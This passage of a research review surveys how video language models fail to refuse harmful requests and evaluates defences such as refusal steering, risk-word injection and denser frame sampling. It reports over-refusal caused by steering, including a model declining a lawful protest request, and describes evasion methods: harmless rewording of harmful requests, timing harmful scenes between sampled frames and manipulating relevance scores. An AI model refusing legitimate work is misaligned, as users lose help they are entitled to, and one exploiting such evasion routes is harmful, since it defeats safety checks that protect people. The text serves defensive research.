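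The averages don't show the large differences between models. MiniCPM-V-4.5 is the exception to the main pattern because it gave harmful answers more often with the harmful wording (64.2% of questions) than with the harmless wording (55.2%). Its refusals still fell from 24.0% with the harmful wording to 2.9% with the harmless one. In InternVideo2.5-8B, the same change in wording hardly affected harmful answers, which went from 34.0% to 36.1%.

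### Do the models understand the footage?

The simplest alternative explanation is that the models do not understand the video. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to fill in a form about every clip, stating where it takes place, how many people are visible, whether there is a weapon and whether anyone makes physical contact. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.5%. The models also wrote short summaries, which a judge compared with those of a stronger model and gave an average score of 3.46 out of 5.

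These tests are only indirect evidence, because a model can count the people in a room without realising that they are committing fraud. High accuracy is also easy to achieve on a question that nearly always has the same answer. On the weapon question, all six models were at least 95.9% accurate, but their macro-F1, which weights rare and common answers equally, was only 0.73 to 0.81. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the lowest overall accuracy, mostly because it counted people correctly in only 38.9% of clips.

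In a second, more direct check on 300 videos from Video-SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's account of the harmful intent with a reference explanation. Of the 1,800 responses, 1,619 (89.94%) matched the reference at least partly. The table compares these results with the models' behaviour in the main experiment.

| Model | Form filled in correctly | Harmful intent recognised | Harmful answers to harmless wording |
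|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.8% | 82.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 86.0% | 42.7% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 95.0% | 92.7% | 36.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.5% | 89.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 88.5% | 95.7% | 47.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 81.1% | 93.7% | 55.2% |

Qwen2-VL-7B missed the intent in 17.7% of the videos and gave harmful answers to 59.1% of the questions. Even if it gave a harmful answer every time it missed the intent, misunderstanding would explain only 17.7 of the 59.1 percentage points, leaving about 41 unexplained. The same calculation leaves between 29 and 49 points unexplained for each of the six models. It assumes that the 300 videos are typical of the full set, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

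So a failure to understand the video is probably a minor cause on these benchmarks. But partial matches counted as recognition, so a strict standard would give lower figures. A model that can identify the harm in a separate test also may not take it into account when answering another question.

The result also applies only to clips that are mainly about the harmful subject. Models cannot recognise harm in frames they never receive, and Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that models rarely mention harmful material inserted into an otherwise ordinary video, even when it is visible in every frame.

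### How strongly does the footage activate refusal?

The third test measures refusal inside the model. Zhang and colleagues computed a refusal direction with the difference of means described earlier, comparing inputs that the model refused with all others. They used text questions from XSTest, which is designed to reveal excessive refusal, and image-text questions from MM-SafetyBench, but no video. They scaled the direction to length one at each layer, projected the hidden state at the last text token onto it, and averaged the projections over the four layers that best separated the two groups. A higher score means that the hidden state lies further in the refusal direction. The table shows the average over 1,250 samples per condition.

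| Model | Harmless words, no video | Harmful words, no video | Harmless words, harmful video | Harmful words, harmful video | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.063 | 0.080 | −0.152 | −0.094 | −0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.114 | 0.006 | −0.134 | −0.125 | −0.17 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 18.2 | 30.9 | 20.7 | 27.3 | 0.20 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −19.3 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 30.2 | 0.83 |
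| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −8.1 | 42.0 | 10.8 | 49.3 | 0.38 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.2 | 23.9 | 9.7 | 16.9 | 0.28 |

The raw scores cannot be compared across models. The direction has length one, but the score also depends on the length of the hidden states, which differs from model to model. A score of 10.8 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 therefore doesn't mean that it is closer to refusing than Qwen2-VL-7B at −0.152. The last column puts the third condition on a scale where harmless words alone score 0 and harmful words alone score 1:

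relative position = (harmless words with video − harmless words alone) / (harmful words alone − harmless words alone)

For MiniCPM-o-4.5 this is (10.8 + 8.1) / (42.0 + 8.1) ≈ 0.38, so the harmful video moved the average hidden state a little over a third as far as harmful words did. In all six models, a harmful video with harmless words scored lower than either harmful words alone or the same video with harmful words. This agrees with the models' behaviour. If a developer set a hidden-state detector's alarm threshold halfway between the two text conditions, the average harmful video with a harmless question would fall below it in five of the six models.

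The results for the two Qwen models look strangest, because harmful footage appears to push them away from refusal. The baseline, which uses harmless questions without a video, may be part of the reason. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91.3% of these questions, presumably because many of them ask about a video that isn't there. If a model replies that it cannot see the video, that may count as a refusal, and its hidden states may also lie towards refusal. MiniCPM-o-4.5 refused only 6.7% of the same questions, so its baseline is more trustworthy.

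A higher average score on this direction does not always mean more refusals. For InternVL3.5-8B, adding the video raised the average score for harmful words from 3.7 to 30.2 but lowered the refusal rate from 82.7% to 53.1%. The scores also vary widely within a condition. For harmful video with harmless words, InternVL3.5-8B's standard deviation was 22.9, about as large as the gap between its two text conditions. When Zhang and colleagues divided the samples into thirds by score, many models still often gave harmful answers to harmlessly worded requests in the highest third.

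A separate check suggests that the direction contains information about refusal in video. Zhang and colleagues fixed the direction and the layers using only text and image-text data, then tested whether the score separated refusals from other responses to video. The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 across the six models. This is less impressive given that the best 5% of 200 random directions reached at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. The check also didn't test whether adding the direction to the hidden states would make a video model refuse.

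### Recognising harm without refusing

The experiments make most sense if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides evidence for this in text models. At the last token of the instruction, hidden states cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they cluster by whether the model refuses. Steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions also had opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish them. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about still images.

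*V-DEAL* measures only refusal inside the model, and its evidence for recognition comes from what the models write. A detector trained to recognise harm might therefore work on videos that score low on the refusal direction, but the experiment did not include one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, place the fault earlier, at the point where the visual information enters the language model. They took the language model's input vectors for words such as "violence" and measured how similar the vectors of the image tokens were to them. In Qwen2-VL, the similarity was lower for attacks that succeeded than for those the model refused, and the gap grew in later layers. They conclude that the danger signal in the picture is too weak to trigger refusal. Their defence strengthens it at the first layer, using

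h′ = h + Σ s(k) · u(k)/‖u(k)‖

where h is the vector of an image token, u(k) is the vector of a risk word, and s(k) is the cosine similarity between them. The sum includes only words whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens was enough to lower attack success, and changing more of them mainly harmed the model's perception.

This account is compatible with the results on video. A model may have enough visual information to describe a weapon when asked, but represent that information too far from the vectors for dangerous words to trigger refusal. The two accounts suggest different defences. If Wang and colleagues' account is right, a defence should strengthen the visual signal before the language model processes it. If the signal is already strong enough but doesn't trigger refusal, a defence can work later by steering the model towards refusal. The similarity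 measurements come from still-image benchmarks and show a correlation, so they aren't enough to determine which account better describes video models.

### Why a prompt can almost eliminate harmful answers

If a model has recognised the harm, an instruction to take the footage into account might be enough to make it refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on half the samples with harmless wording, without changing the models' weights. Average attack success was 0.80%, compared with 48.33% in the main experiment. With eight worked examples added to the prompt, it was 0.09%. On another benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 0.14% with the prompt alone, slightly lower than the 0.34% that earlier researchers had achieved by fine-tuning it.

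Zhang and colleagues say the prompt makes the model reason in words about the visual evidence before it decides. The basic prompt they print is more general. It instructs the model to look at both the video and the question, to treat a request as harmful if there is any realistic chance of harm, to refuse when unsure, and never to give step-by-step guidance on risky topics. It has no instruction to describe the footage in writing, although each of the eight examples contains such a description. The result may therefore come as much from general caution as from reasoning about the video.

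The test did not measure over-refusal. Every video in it was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have received a perfect score. InternVideo2.5-8B did this with the eight examples, refusing all 2,510 requests. With the basic prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 36.8% of requests and gave safe answers to 62.9%, so its low attack success was not just the result of blanket refusal. However, a safe answer can still be vague or unhelpful.

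A milder prompt had much less effect. Liu and colleagues told three models of 72 to 78 billion parameters to check the text or image carefully and reject dangerous content. On the harmlessly worded requests in Video-SafetyBench, this reduced the attack success rate by only 3% to 18% in relative terms, for example from 74.0% to 60.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On HADES, an image-text benchmark, the same prompt reduced it by 64% to 78%. The comparison with *V-DEAL* is rough because the models and judges differ, but it suggests that a general reminder to be safe is not enough for video and that the stronger prompt's instruction to refuse in doubtful cases matters.

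The stronger prompt's success shows that the models can refuse these requests with their existing weights, so a complete lack of refusal ability is an unlikely explanation. It does not show that they refuse because of what they see, since the instruction to refuse when unsure could produce the same result without any use of the video. Asking the same models the same questions about harmless clips would test this. If they answered those and still refused the harmful ones, the prompt would have connected recognition to refusal, but if they refused both, it would only have made them refuse more.

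## Can a refusal direction learned from text protect a video model?

A refusal direction computed from text alone made three of four video models refuse most harmful requests about footage. D'Incà and colleagues used this direction in MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), a method that needs no training and no harmful pictures or videos. The fourth model hardly changed. The experiments did not include harmless videos, so they don't show whether MARS also makes the models refuse harmless requests about footage.

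Unlike *V-DEAL*, MARS also tests whether adding a refusal direction to the hidden states makes a video model refuse.

### Computing the direction and correcting for pictures

D'Incà and colleagues first computed the difference of means described earlier. They gave each model 100 malicious and 100 ordinary instructions, all in text. At each layer, they compared the mean hidden states at the last input token for the malicious instructions the model refused and the ordinary ones it answered, then scaled the resulting direction d to length one.

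The model must already refuse some harmful text, but it need not do so reliably. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, but steering it along the resulting refusal direction raised refusals of harmful inputs by 28 and 32 percentage points on two still-image benchmarks.

Used as it stands, the direction works badly, because attaching a picture moves the hidden state towards refusal whatever the picture shows. In Gemma 3 4B, safe and unsafe pictures both projected strongly onto d. D'Incà and colleagues measured how well d separates the two kinds with

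Sep = (mean cos(h, d) over unsafe pictures) − (mean cos(h, d) over safe pictures)

This was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. They attribute this to a large common component that all pictures add to the hidden state and that points partly along d.

To estimate the common component, they ran randomly coloured pictures with no recognisable content through the model and averaged the hidden states. They then subtract this average from the hidden state of every new input:

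h(c) = h − μ(coloured)

The main experiments used 128 coloured pictures, but eight gave almost the same results. After this re-centring, Sep rose in all three models.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows what the subtraction does. In that example, the harmful text requests averaged (5, 4) and the harmless ones (1, 1), so d = (0.8, 0.6). The projections of these averages onto d are 6.4 and 1.4. Suppose the coloured pictures average (6, 2), which has a projection of 6.

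| Input | Hidden state | Projection onto d | Re-centred state | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful clip | (8, 0.5) | 6.7 | (2, −1.5) | 0.7 |
| Holiday clip | (5, 1) | 4.6 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |
| Knife-sharpening clip | (6.5, 2) | 6.4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |

Before re-centring, all three projections are positive, and even the holiday clip is closer to the average refused text than to the average answered one. After re-centring, the holiday clip's projection is negative and the harmful clip's is still positive, so the sign now distinguishes the two clips.

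Like steering with a fixed strength, however, the subtraction changes every projection by the same amount, so it only moves the threshold. It requires no harmful pictures, but still leaves the harmless knife clip on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Deciding when, how far and where to steer

MARS steers an input only if its re-centred projection is positive:

s = max(0, h(c) · d) d

The length of the push depends on how far the re-centred state lies from the nearer of the two text averages, which the method centres as well:

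r = min(‖h(c) − μ(answered)‖, ‖h(c) − μ(refused)‖)

h′ = h + αs, with α = r/‖s‖

D'Incà and colleagues reason that a step of at most r keeps the hidden state in a region that the text examples cover. A longer step might produce a hidden state unlike any the model has had before and degrade the answer.

Whenever s is not zero, s/‖s‖ is d, so αs equals r·d regardless of the size of the projection. Even an input with a barely positive projection therefore gets a push of length r. In the example, suppose the centred text averages are (2, 1.5) for refused requests and (−2, −1.5) for answered ones. The harmful clip is 3 away from the nearer average, so the push raises its projection from 0.7 to 3.7. The knife clip is about 2.1 away, so its projection rises from 0.4 to about 2.5, roughly the same as the average refused request's. MARS does not change the holiday clip, but it would probably make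 the model refuse the question about knives.

The method applies the push at every position of the input but only at the first token of the answer, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses. Unlike the method of Wei and colleagues, it needs no extra pass through the model, so the running time stays about the same.

D'Incà and colleagues also used text to choose the layer. They gave each layer three scores based on another 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. The first is the cosine similarity between d and the same direction computed from the new instructions. The second is the share of new instructions that lie nearer to the correct text average. The third is how far the harmless instructions fall, on average, below the midpoint between refused and answered requests. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, added the three and picked the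 layer with the highest total. In the five main models, that layer was between 22 and 26. Steering at all layers instead worked much worse. Gemma 3 and Molmo2, an open model for images and video, then refused fewer than 1% of unsafe pictures, and InternVL 3.5's accuracy on a benchmark of exam questions fell from 36.5% to 18.0%.

### Refusals on video

For the video test, D'Incà and colleagues used the harmful clips of Video-SafetyBench with harmlessly worded questions and searched the answers for stock refusal phrases. They compared MARS with three other defences:

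- ECSO makes the model check its own answer and write a new one if it finds the first unsafe.
- AdaSteer is an earlier steering method that, like MARS, gets its directions from text alone. It was designed for text models.
- SASA trains a classifier on hidden states and replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal. Its training data include images, jailbreaks and ordinary tasks.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

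| Defence | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Molmo2 8B | InternVL 3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 26.2% | 28.8% | 4.7% |
| ECSO | 32.0% | 34.9% | 47.2% | 9.0% |
| AdaSteer | 49.7% | 67.8% | 39.6% | 6.6% |
| MARS | 88.2% | 78.2% | 69.2% | 11.9% |
| SASA | 40.3% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 76.9% |

(For Molmo2 with MARS, the results by category average 67.8%, slightly below the headline figure.)

On the first three models, the text direction carried over to video in the strictest sense, because the same vector worked in the same model and was made without any video data. On Qwen3-VL, MARS did much better than the trained classifier. SASA's refusal rates range from 40.3% to 88.6%, so training on multimodal data does not guarantee good results on video either.

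InternVL 3.5 is the exception, though D'Incà and colleagues play this down. They point out that its refusals rose 2.5-fold, in line with the other models, but the rise started from 4.7%, so the model still fails to refuse 88% of harmful requests. The failure is specific to video. On the still images of HADES, MARS raised this model's refusals of harmlessly worded requests from 16.7% to 88.3%.

A lack of evidence in the hidden states is an unlikely cause, because SASA also reads hidden states and reached 76.9% on the same clips. This assumes that SASA does not flag nearly every video, which the test could not check. The re-centring is a more plausible cause. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the common component from coloured still pictures, and a clip may move InternVL's hidden states differently. The re-centred projection could then be negative for most harmful clips, and MARS would never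 steer them. Alternatively, MARS may steer them but the model answers anyway. *V-DEAL* found something similar in InternVL 3.5, where adding the video to a harmful question raised the average refusal score but lowered the refusal rate. Counting how often the projection is positive on harmful clips would distinguish the two explanations. If it is rarely positive, averaging over randomly coloured clips instead of still pictures might be an easy fix.

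### What the extra refusals cost

All the evidence on harmless inputs comes from still pictures. D'Incà and colleagues had the models describe 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures, and tested their general ability on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images. Without a defence, no model refused to describe more than 0.5% of the safe pictures.

| Model | Safe pictures refused, MARS without re-centring | Safe pictures refused, MARS | Unsafe pictures refused, MARS | MMMU accuracy, no defence | MMMU accuracy, MARS |
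|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.8% | 2.2% | 78.5% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 38.2% |
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2% | 7.3% | 68.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 63.9% | 10.3% | 70.4% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0% | 1.3% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The text direction is usable in Molmo2 and InternVL 3.5 only with re-centring. Without it, Molmo2 refuses 99.2% of safe pictures and 97.1% of unsafe ones, so it hardly distinguishes between them. In Qwen3-VL, re-centring lowers refusals of safe pictures by about 13 percentage points, but it also lowers refusals of unsafe pictures from 97.9% to 78.5%.

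A low over-refusal rate on one task does not guarantee a low rate on another. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refuses only 0.6% of safe pictures, the lowest rate in the table, yet its MMMU accuracy drops by 12.6 points, about a quarter of its correct answers. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal. If so, exam questions trigger the steering far more often than requests to describe a picture, and questions about harmless videos might too. AdaSteer looks like the better choice for this model. With it, the refusal rate on harmful video was 67.8%, ten points lower than with MARS, and MMMU accuracy was 52.0%.

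Some of the gain on Video-SafetyBench may be over-refusal. In the benchmark's category for legal, medical and other specialised advice, where the danger is often doubtful, MARS raised Qwen3.5's refusals from 2.1% to 81.2%. In one sample conversation, a sign reads "Stop the Candidate" and the user asks how to organise the activity on the sign to demonstrate public opposition. Without steering, Qwen3-VL advised on planning a lawful demonstration. With MARS, it first declined to help with "illegal or harmful activities", then explained how to plan a peaceful protest. The phrase search counts this answer as a refusal of a harmful request, although the request was arguably legitimate and the model still helped.

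### Strengthening the danger signal in the footage

MARS acts late in the language model, while Risk Awareness Injection, a defence by Wang and colleagues, acts at the first layer. It adds the vectors of nine danger words, including "violence", "fraud" and "weapons", to a few image tokens. For example, if an image token has a cosine similarity of 0.08 to "fraud" and the threshold is lower than that, the defence adds a vector of length 0.08 in the direction of "fraud". It does this once, while the model reads the input. This raised the average response time from 2.35 to 2.66 seconds.

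Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Video-SafetyBench. They report attack success, so lower is better here.

| Model | Harmful wording, before | Harmful wording, after | Harmless wording, before | Harmless wording, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6% | 2.0% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 3.2% | 41.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

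Risk Awareness Injection and MARS were scored differently and tested under different conditions, so the injection's apparently better results don't establish that it is the stronger defence. An answer that neither refuses nor helps counts against MARS but in favour of Risk Awareness Injection. Wang and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. It lists forbidden topics, including violence, weapons and fraud, and tells the model to refuse if any part of the image or question relates to them. In *V-DEAL*, a strict prompt alone cut harmful answers from about 48% to under 1%. Because all runs used the same prompt, the table shows what the injection adds to the prompt, not what it would achieve alone. The injection may work partly by making the footage resemble the topics the prompt forbids.

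The baseline also differs from earlier results. Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 68.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with harmless wording, about twice the 33.1% in the table. The system prompt and a different judge could explain the difference.

There are also irregularities in the still-image results. Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate with the defence is 0.00% in the text but 4.71% in the corresponding table. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rate with the defence is 15.3% of the undefended rate, to within rounding, in every category and for every type of attack. Separate measurements would not normally produce such a constant ratio. The video results do not have this pattern, but they need independent replication before a developer relies on them.

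Wang and colleagues measured ordinary performance only on still images, where the loss was small. Qwen3-VL's score on MM-Vet, for example, fell from 60.1 to 59.9. This method's rate of over-refusal on harmless video is therefore also unknown.

### Steering a model that makes videos

A video generator outputs footage, so it has no verbal refusal to steer towards. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, computes hidden states for small patches of the video being generated. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, steer these hidden states so that the model produces a related but harmless scene.

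Their direction comes from the generator's own videos. They had each model make 500 videos from risky prompts, and a classifier labelled every video as safe or unsafe. They averaged each video's hidden states over all patches and the first half of the steps, then searched for the direction most strongly related to the labels. The technique is called supervised principal component analysis, but with only two labels it reduces to a familiar formula:

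δ = (μ(safe) − μ(unsafe)) / ‖μ(safe) − μ(unsafe)‖

So the procedure carries over from language models, with a new contrast and new data. During generation, REINS adds λδ to the hidden states at one layer, where λ sets the strength. It does this only in the first half of the steps, which settle the content and broad movements. It then rescales each coordinate to its previous overall size, because the addition alone can distort the colours.

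The best layer to steer is about halfway through the network, although the hidden states separate safe from unsafe videos more clearly in deeper layers. In early layers, the model has not yet combined the prompt and the noisy video into anything recognisably harmful, so steering has little effect. Steering in late layers leaves too few layers to turn the changed states into a coherent scene. The video breaks down, and the classifier labels all the ruined footage safe, giving a safety rate of 100%. Choosing a layer by safety rate alone would therefore have favoured these late layers, so Kundu and colleagues accepted only layers at which video quality stayed close to that of the unsteered model.

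Across nine generators with 1.3 to 5 billion parameters, REINS raised the average share of safe videos from 51% to 74% on one benchmark and from 25% to 46% on another, leaving more than half the videos on the second unsafe. The figures suggest some loss of visual quality, though Kundu and colleagues describe quality as preserved. An automatic judge rated the steered video above the unsteered one on visual quality in 38.9% of comparisons on the first benchmark and 47.4% on the second, where 50% would mean no difference. For the three generators that animate a starting picture, the share was only 12% to 20% on the first benchmark. REINS also has no equivalent of MARS's check for a positive projection, so it alters videos from harmless prompts too.

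Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, transferred a direction from text into a video generator. They computed it in a language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They then translated it into the generator's coordinates with a mapping fitted on about 27,000 harmless texts, so they needed no unsafe data from the generator. With Llama 3.1 8B as the source model and the strongest steering, about 7% of 286 harmful prompts still produced a video that automatic detectors flagged. Poppi and colleagues compare this with about 75%, but that figure comes from steering the generator towards harm, so the difference overstates the benefit over no defence. They steer only the generator's text encoder, which processes the prompt. In a generator that animates a picture, harm that enters through the picture would bypass this defence.

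## What can a defence do when harmful footage is lost before the language model sees it?

The models in *V-DEAL* usually recognised harmful footage but failed to refuse, so a defence could make use of that recognition. When a harmful scene is short or fills only a small part of the picture, information about it may never reach the language model. A defence then has to act earlier, by changing which frames the model samples or which visual tokens it keeps, or by reading the embeddings before the model compresses them. Researchers have tested some of these options, but mostly on still images or AI-generated video.

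### Where a video model loses information

Frame sampling discards by far the most footage. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues list 17 video models from 2024 and 2025. Many sample 8 to 32 frames regardless of the video's length, and others sample one or two per second. A ten-minute video at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so a model that samples 16 of them uses fewer than one in a thousand.

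Token compression then shrinks what is left. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens B, so N frames with P tokens each and a question of L tokens must satisfy

N · P + L ≤ B

Many models therefore reduce P, the number of tokens per frame. A common method averages each two-by-two block of tokens, which turns a 14-by-14 grid (196 tokens) into a 7-by-7 grid (49 tokens). If a harmful detail fills one of the four tokens in a block, it makes up only a quarter of the average.

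Finally, the language model may give the visual tokens too little weight relative to the text. Cao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-Video-7B with 100 videos for each of three kinds of harmful content. A probe of the vision encoder alone recognised the harmful videos considerably more often than the complete model did, although the two did about equally well on harmless videos. The encoder's output therefore still contained evidence that the complete model did not use but that a detector reading the embeddings could have.

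Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, distinguish omission from suppression. Under omission, the model never samples the harmful frames. Under suppression, it samples them, but they leave almost no trace in the embeddings. Write H for the set of frames with harmful content, S for the set that the model samples, and g for the encoder, projector and compression together. Then

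omission: S ∩ H = ∅

suppression: g(sampled frames with the harm) ≈ g(sampled frames without it)

Omission is often incomplete, and a harmful frame or two gets through. Zhu and colleagues also use "suppression" for some cases where they think the language model gives the footage too little weight. In those cases the footage may still change the embeddings clearly, so a detector that reads them might work.

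### How many frames would catch a ten-second event?

Suppose a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, including the first and the last. There are 15 gaps between the frames, so each gap lasts 600/15 = 40 seconds. If a ten-second event starts at a random time, a sampled frame falls within it about 10/40, or a quarter, of the time. The exact figure is slightly lower, because the frames at the two ends almost never help. The event can start at any point in the first 590 seconds, and each of the 14 inner frames catches it for ten seconds' worth of starting points:

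14 × 10 / 590 ≈ 23.7%

To guarantee a hit, the gaps must be no longer than the event. With both ends included, a video of length T and an event of length d require

N = T/d + 1

frames, rounded up. That is 61 frames here, nearly four times as many. *SafeWatch* (2024), a paper about a video-moderation model, gives a figure of 256 tokens per frame for the InternVL2 models. At that rate, the input would grow from 4,096 to 15,616 visual tokens. A guarantee for one-second events would take 601 frames and about 154,000 tokens.

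The 23.7% figure holds if the event's timing is unrelated to the sampling times. Someone who knows those times can place a short scene between them. Choosing the times at random would prevent this, but it doesn't improve the average chance of catching the scene. With 16 independent random frames, the probability that at least one lands in the scene is 1 − (1 − 10/600)¹⁶ ≈ 23.6%.

A single frame from the harmful event may also not be enough. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) studies videos that become harmful only when the viewer combines their parts. In one test with real social media videos, participants who watched the harmful videos in full judged 93.75% of them harmful. A separate group that watched only isolated parts in shuffled order judged 6.25% of them harmful. With 61 frames, the model would be certain to receive at least one frame from any ten-second event, but it might not receive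 enough to understand the event.

### Cleaning the sampled frames hardly helps

Zhu and colleagues built DEFTEVAL to test whether existing input-level defences help against omission and suppression. These defences change the pixels of frames the model has already sampled, for example by removing noise, rebuilding the picture or covering suspicious patches. The test covered every combination of five video models, eleven defences, five attacks (three omission and two suppression) and three kinds of content (crime, pornography and violence). There were 825 combinations, with 100 videos for each.

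Zhu and colleagues used only videos whose harmful content the undefended model had missed, so the detection rate without a defence is zero. With a defence, the models detected the harm in an average of 4.9% of omission cases and 3.0% of suppression cases. A few combinations of defence, model and attack did much better. With one patch-removal defence, LLaVA-Video-32B detected pornography in 41% of cases under one of the omission attacks.

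Even these low rates may overstate how well the defences work. Any change to the pixels might tip a borderline answer from no to yes, and the study did not test a meaningless change for comparison. The detection rate also covers only harmful videos, so it does not measure false alarms.

An analysis of variance measures how much of the variation in detection rates each factor explains on its own: 25.4% for the model, 9.4% for the kind of content, 7.9% for the attack and 3.1% for the defence. The choice of defence may still matter, because the remaining 54.2% includes every case in which a defence helps one model but not another. The defence's share would also be small if all eleven defences did very little.

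Zhu and colleagues tested whether the defences make harm easier to recognise in the embeddings. Using SigLIP, a vision encoder that can match pictures with text, they measured how similar each frame's embedding was to a description of the harm before and after each defence. Under omission, the harmful clip occupied about one of the 32 sampled frames, so they measured how far the most similar frame stood out from the median frame. Under suppression, every frame contained the harm, so they took the change in similarity to the correct description and subtracted the change for the other two kinds of harm. No defence raised these measures by more than 1.3%. Several made the harm harder to recognise, and VideoPure, the only one designed for video, lowered the measure by 21.1% under omission and 29.3% under suppression.

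If a hidden-state detector averages over all 32 frames, the one remaining harmful frame makes up only about 3% of the average. A detector that scores each frame separately and takes the highest score might still catch it, though DEFTEVAL did not test one.

### What changes without compression

Zhu and colleagues also switched off or reduced token compression in each model, then repeated the suppression attacks with the two defences that had worked best against them. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. The table shows the change for each model in percentage points, next to its average detection rate in the main experiment.

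| Model | Average detection rate | Crime | Pornography | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that compression discards the harmful evidence in these cases. The result supports this for some videos, but the models still missed 89% of the videos when given more tokens. The encoder may have lost the evidence in those videos, or the language model may have received it and given it too little weight. A detector on the uncompressed embeddings could help distinguish these explanations.

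The ten highest detection rates in the main experiment were all for pornography. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to pornography often being recognisable from a single frame, while crime and violence depend more on the sequence of events. With VideoPure, the models still detected more of the pornography (7.3%) than of the crime (1.6%) or violence (1.4%). VideoPure relies on estimates of the motion between neighbouring frames, but the sampled frames can be several seconds apart, so these estimates don't correspond to any real motion.

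The compression test only partly fits this explanation. More detail within each frame adds no information about the order of events, yet it raised LLaVA-Video-32B's detection of crime by 17 points, more than it raised detection of pornography. At least some of the crime must have been recognisable from individual frames.

### Why a later defence cannot recover the evidence

DEFTEVAL did not test embedding-space defences. It excluded FARE, for example, because FARE changes the encoder's weights. But we can still infer that any defence that acts only after compression has a similar limit.

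Suppose a harmless video and the same video with a harmful scene inserted produce identical embeddings. A detector that computes a score from the embeddings and the user's question will give both videos the same score when the question is the same, so it flags both or neither. The language model computes all its hidden states from these same inputs, so the hidden states are also identical, and any steering rule based on them makes the same change in both cases. Better training data or a better refusal direction would not help these defences distinguish the two videos.

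If the model samples no frames from an inserted harmful scene, and the insertion does not change which other frames it samples, it receives the same frames as it would from the original harmless video. A detector that uses only those frames and flags 5% of the original videos would therefore also flag 5% of the altered ones, however well it recognises harm in the frames it receives.

Suppression makes the embeddings only nearly equal, so the limit is less strict. Suppose the score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two sets of embeddings. Then

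|D(z, q) − D(z′, q)| ≤ K‖z − z′‖

With K = 2 and a distance of 0.01, the two scores differ by at most 0.02. A more sensitive detector has a larger K, but it may also react more strongly to harmless differences, such as a change in lighting. The detector can separate the videos reliably only if the harmful footage shifts the embeddings in a consistent way that ordinary variation rarely does.

Ignoring the order of frames has the same consequence. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, prove this for a checker that scores every frame and keeps the highest score. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the highest score, so the checker cannot separate a harmful clip from a harmless shuffled copy. They also examined generated clips that were harmful as a whole but passed a check of 8 of their 97 frames. A check of all 97 found an unsafe frame in about a third of these clips.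 The rest passed, so checking more frames would not have caught them. Human viewers blocked 70.6% of the clips that had passed the 8-frame check, but only 16.0% of the shuffled copies. A detector that takes order into account separated the clips from their shuffled copies with an AUROC of 0.74, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone.

The argument doesn't apply to defences that act before the loss. A different sampling rule passes different frames to the encoder, and a detector before compression receives vectors that still contain the full detail of each sampled frame. A defence can also go back to the original video. Encoder hardening acts early enough too, but it cannot supply evidence that the original encoder misses.

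### Covering the whole video

Zhu and colleagues call for sampling methods that guarantee coverage of safety-relevant scenes. Choosing frames by their relevance to the user's question does not guarantee this, because an attacker can manipulate the relevance scores, as two of the three omission attacks in DEFTEVAL did. A developer could add evenly spaced frames to those chosen by relevance, which would at least limit the longest gap between sampled frames.

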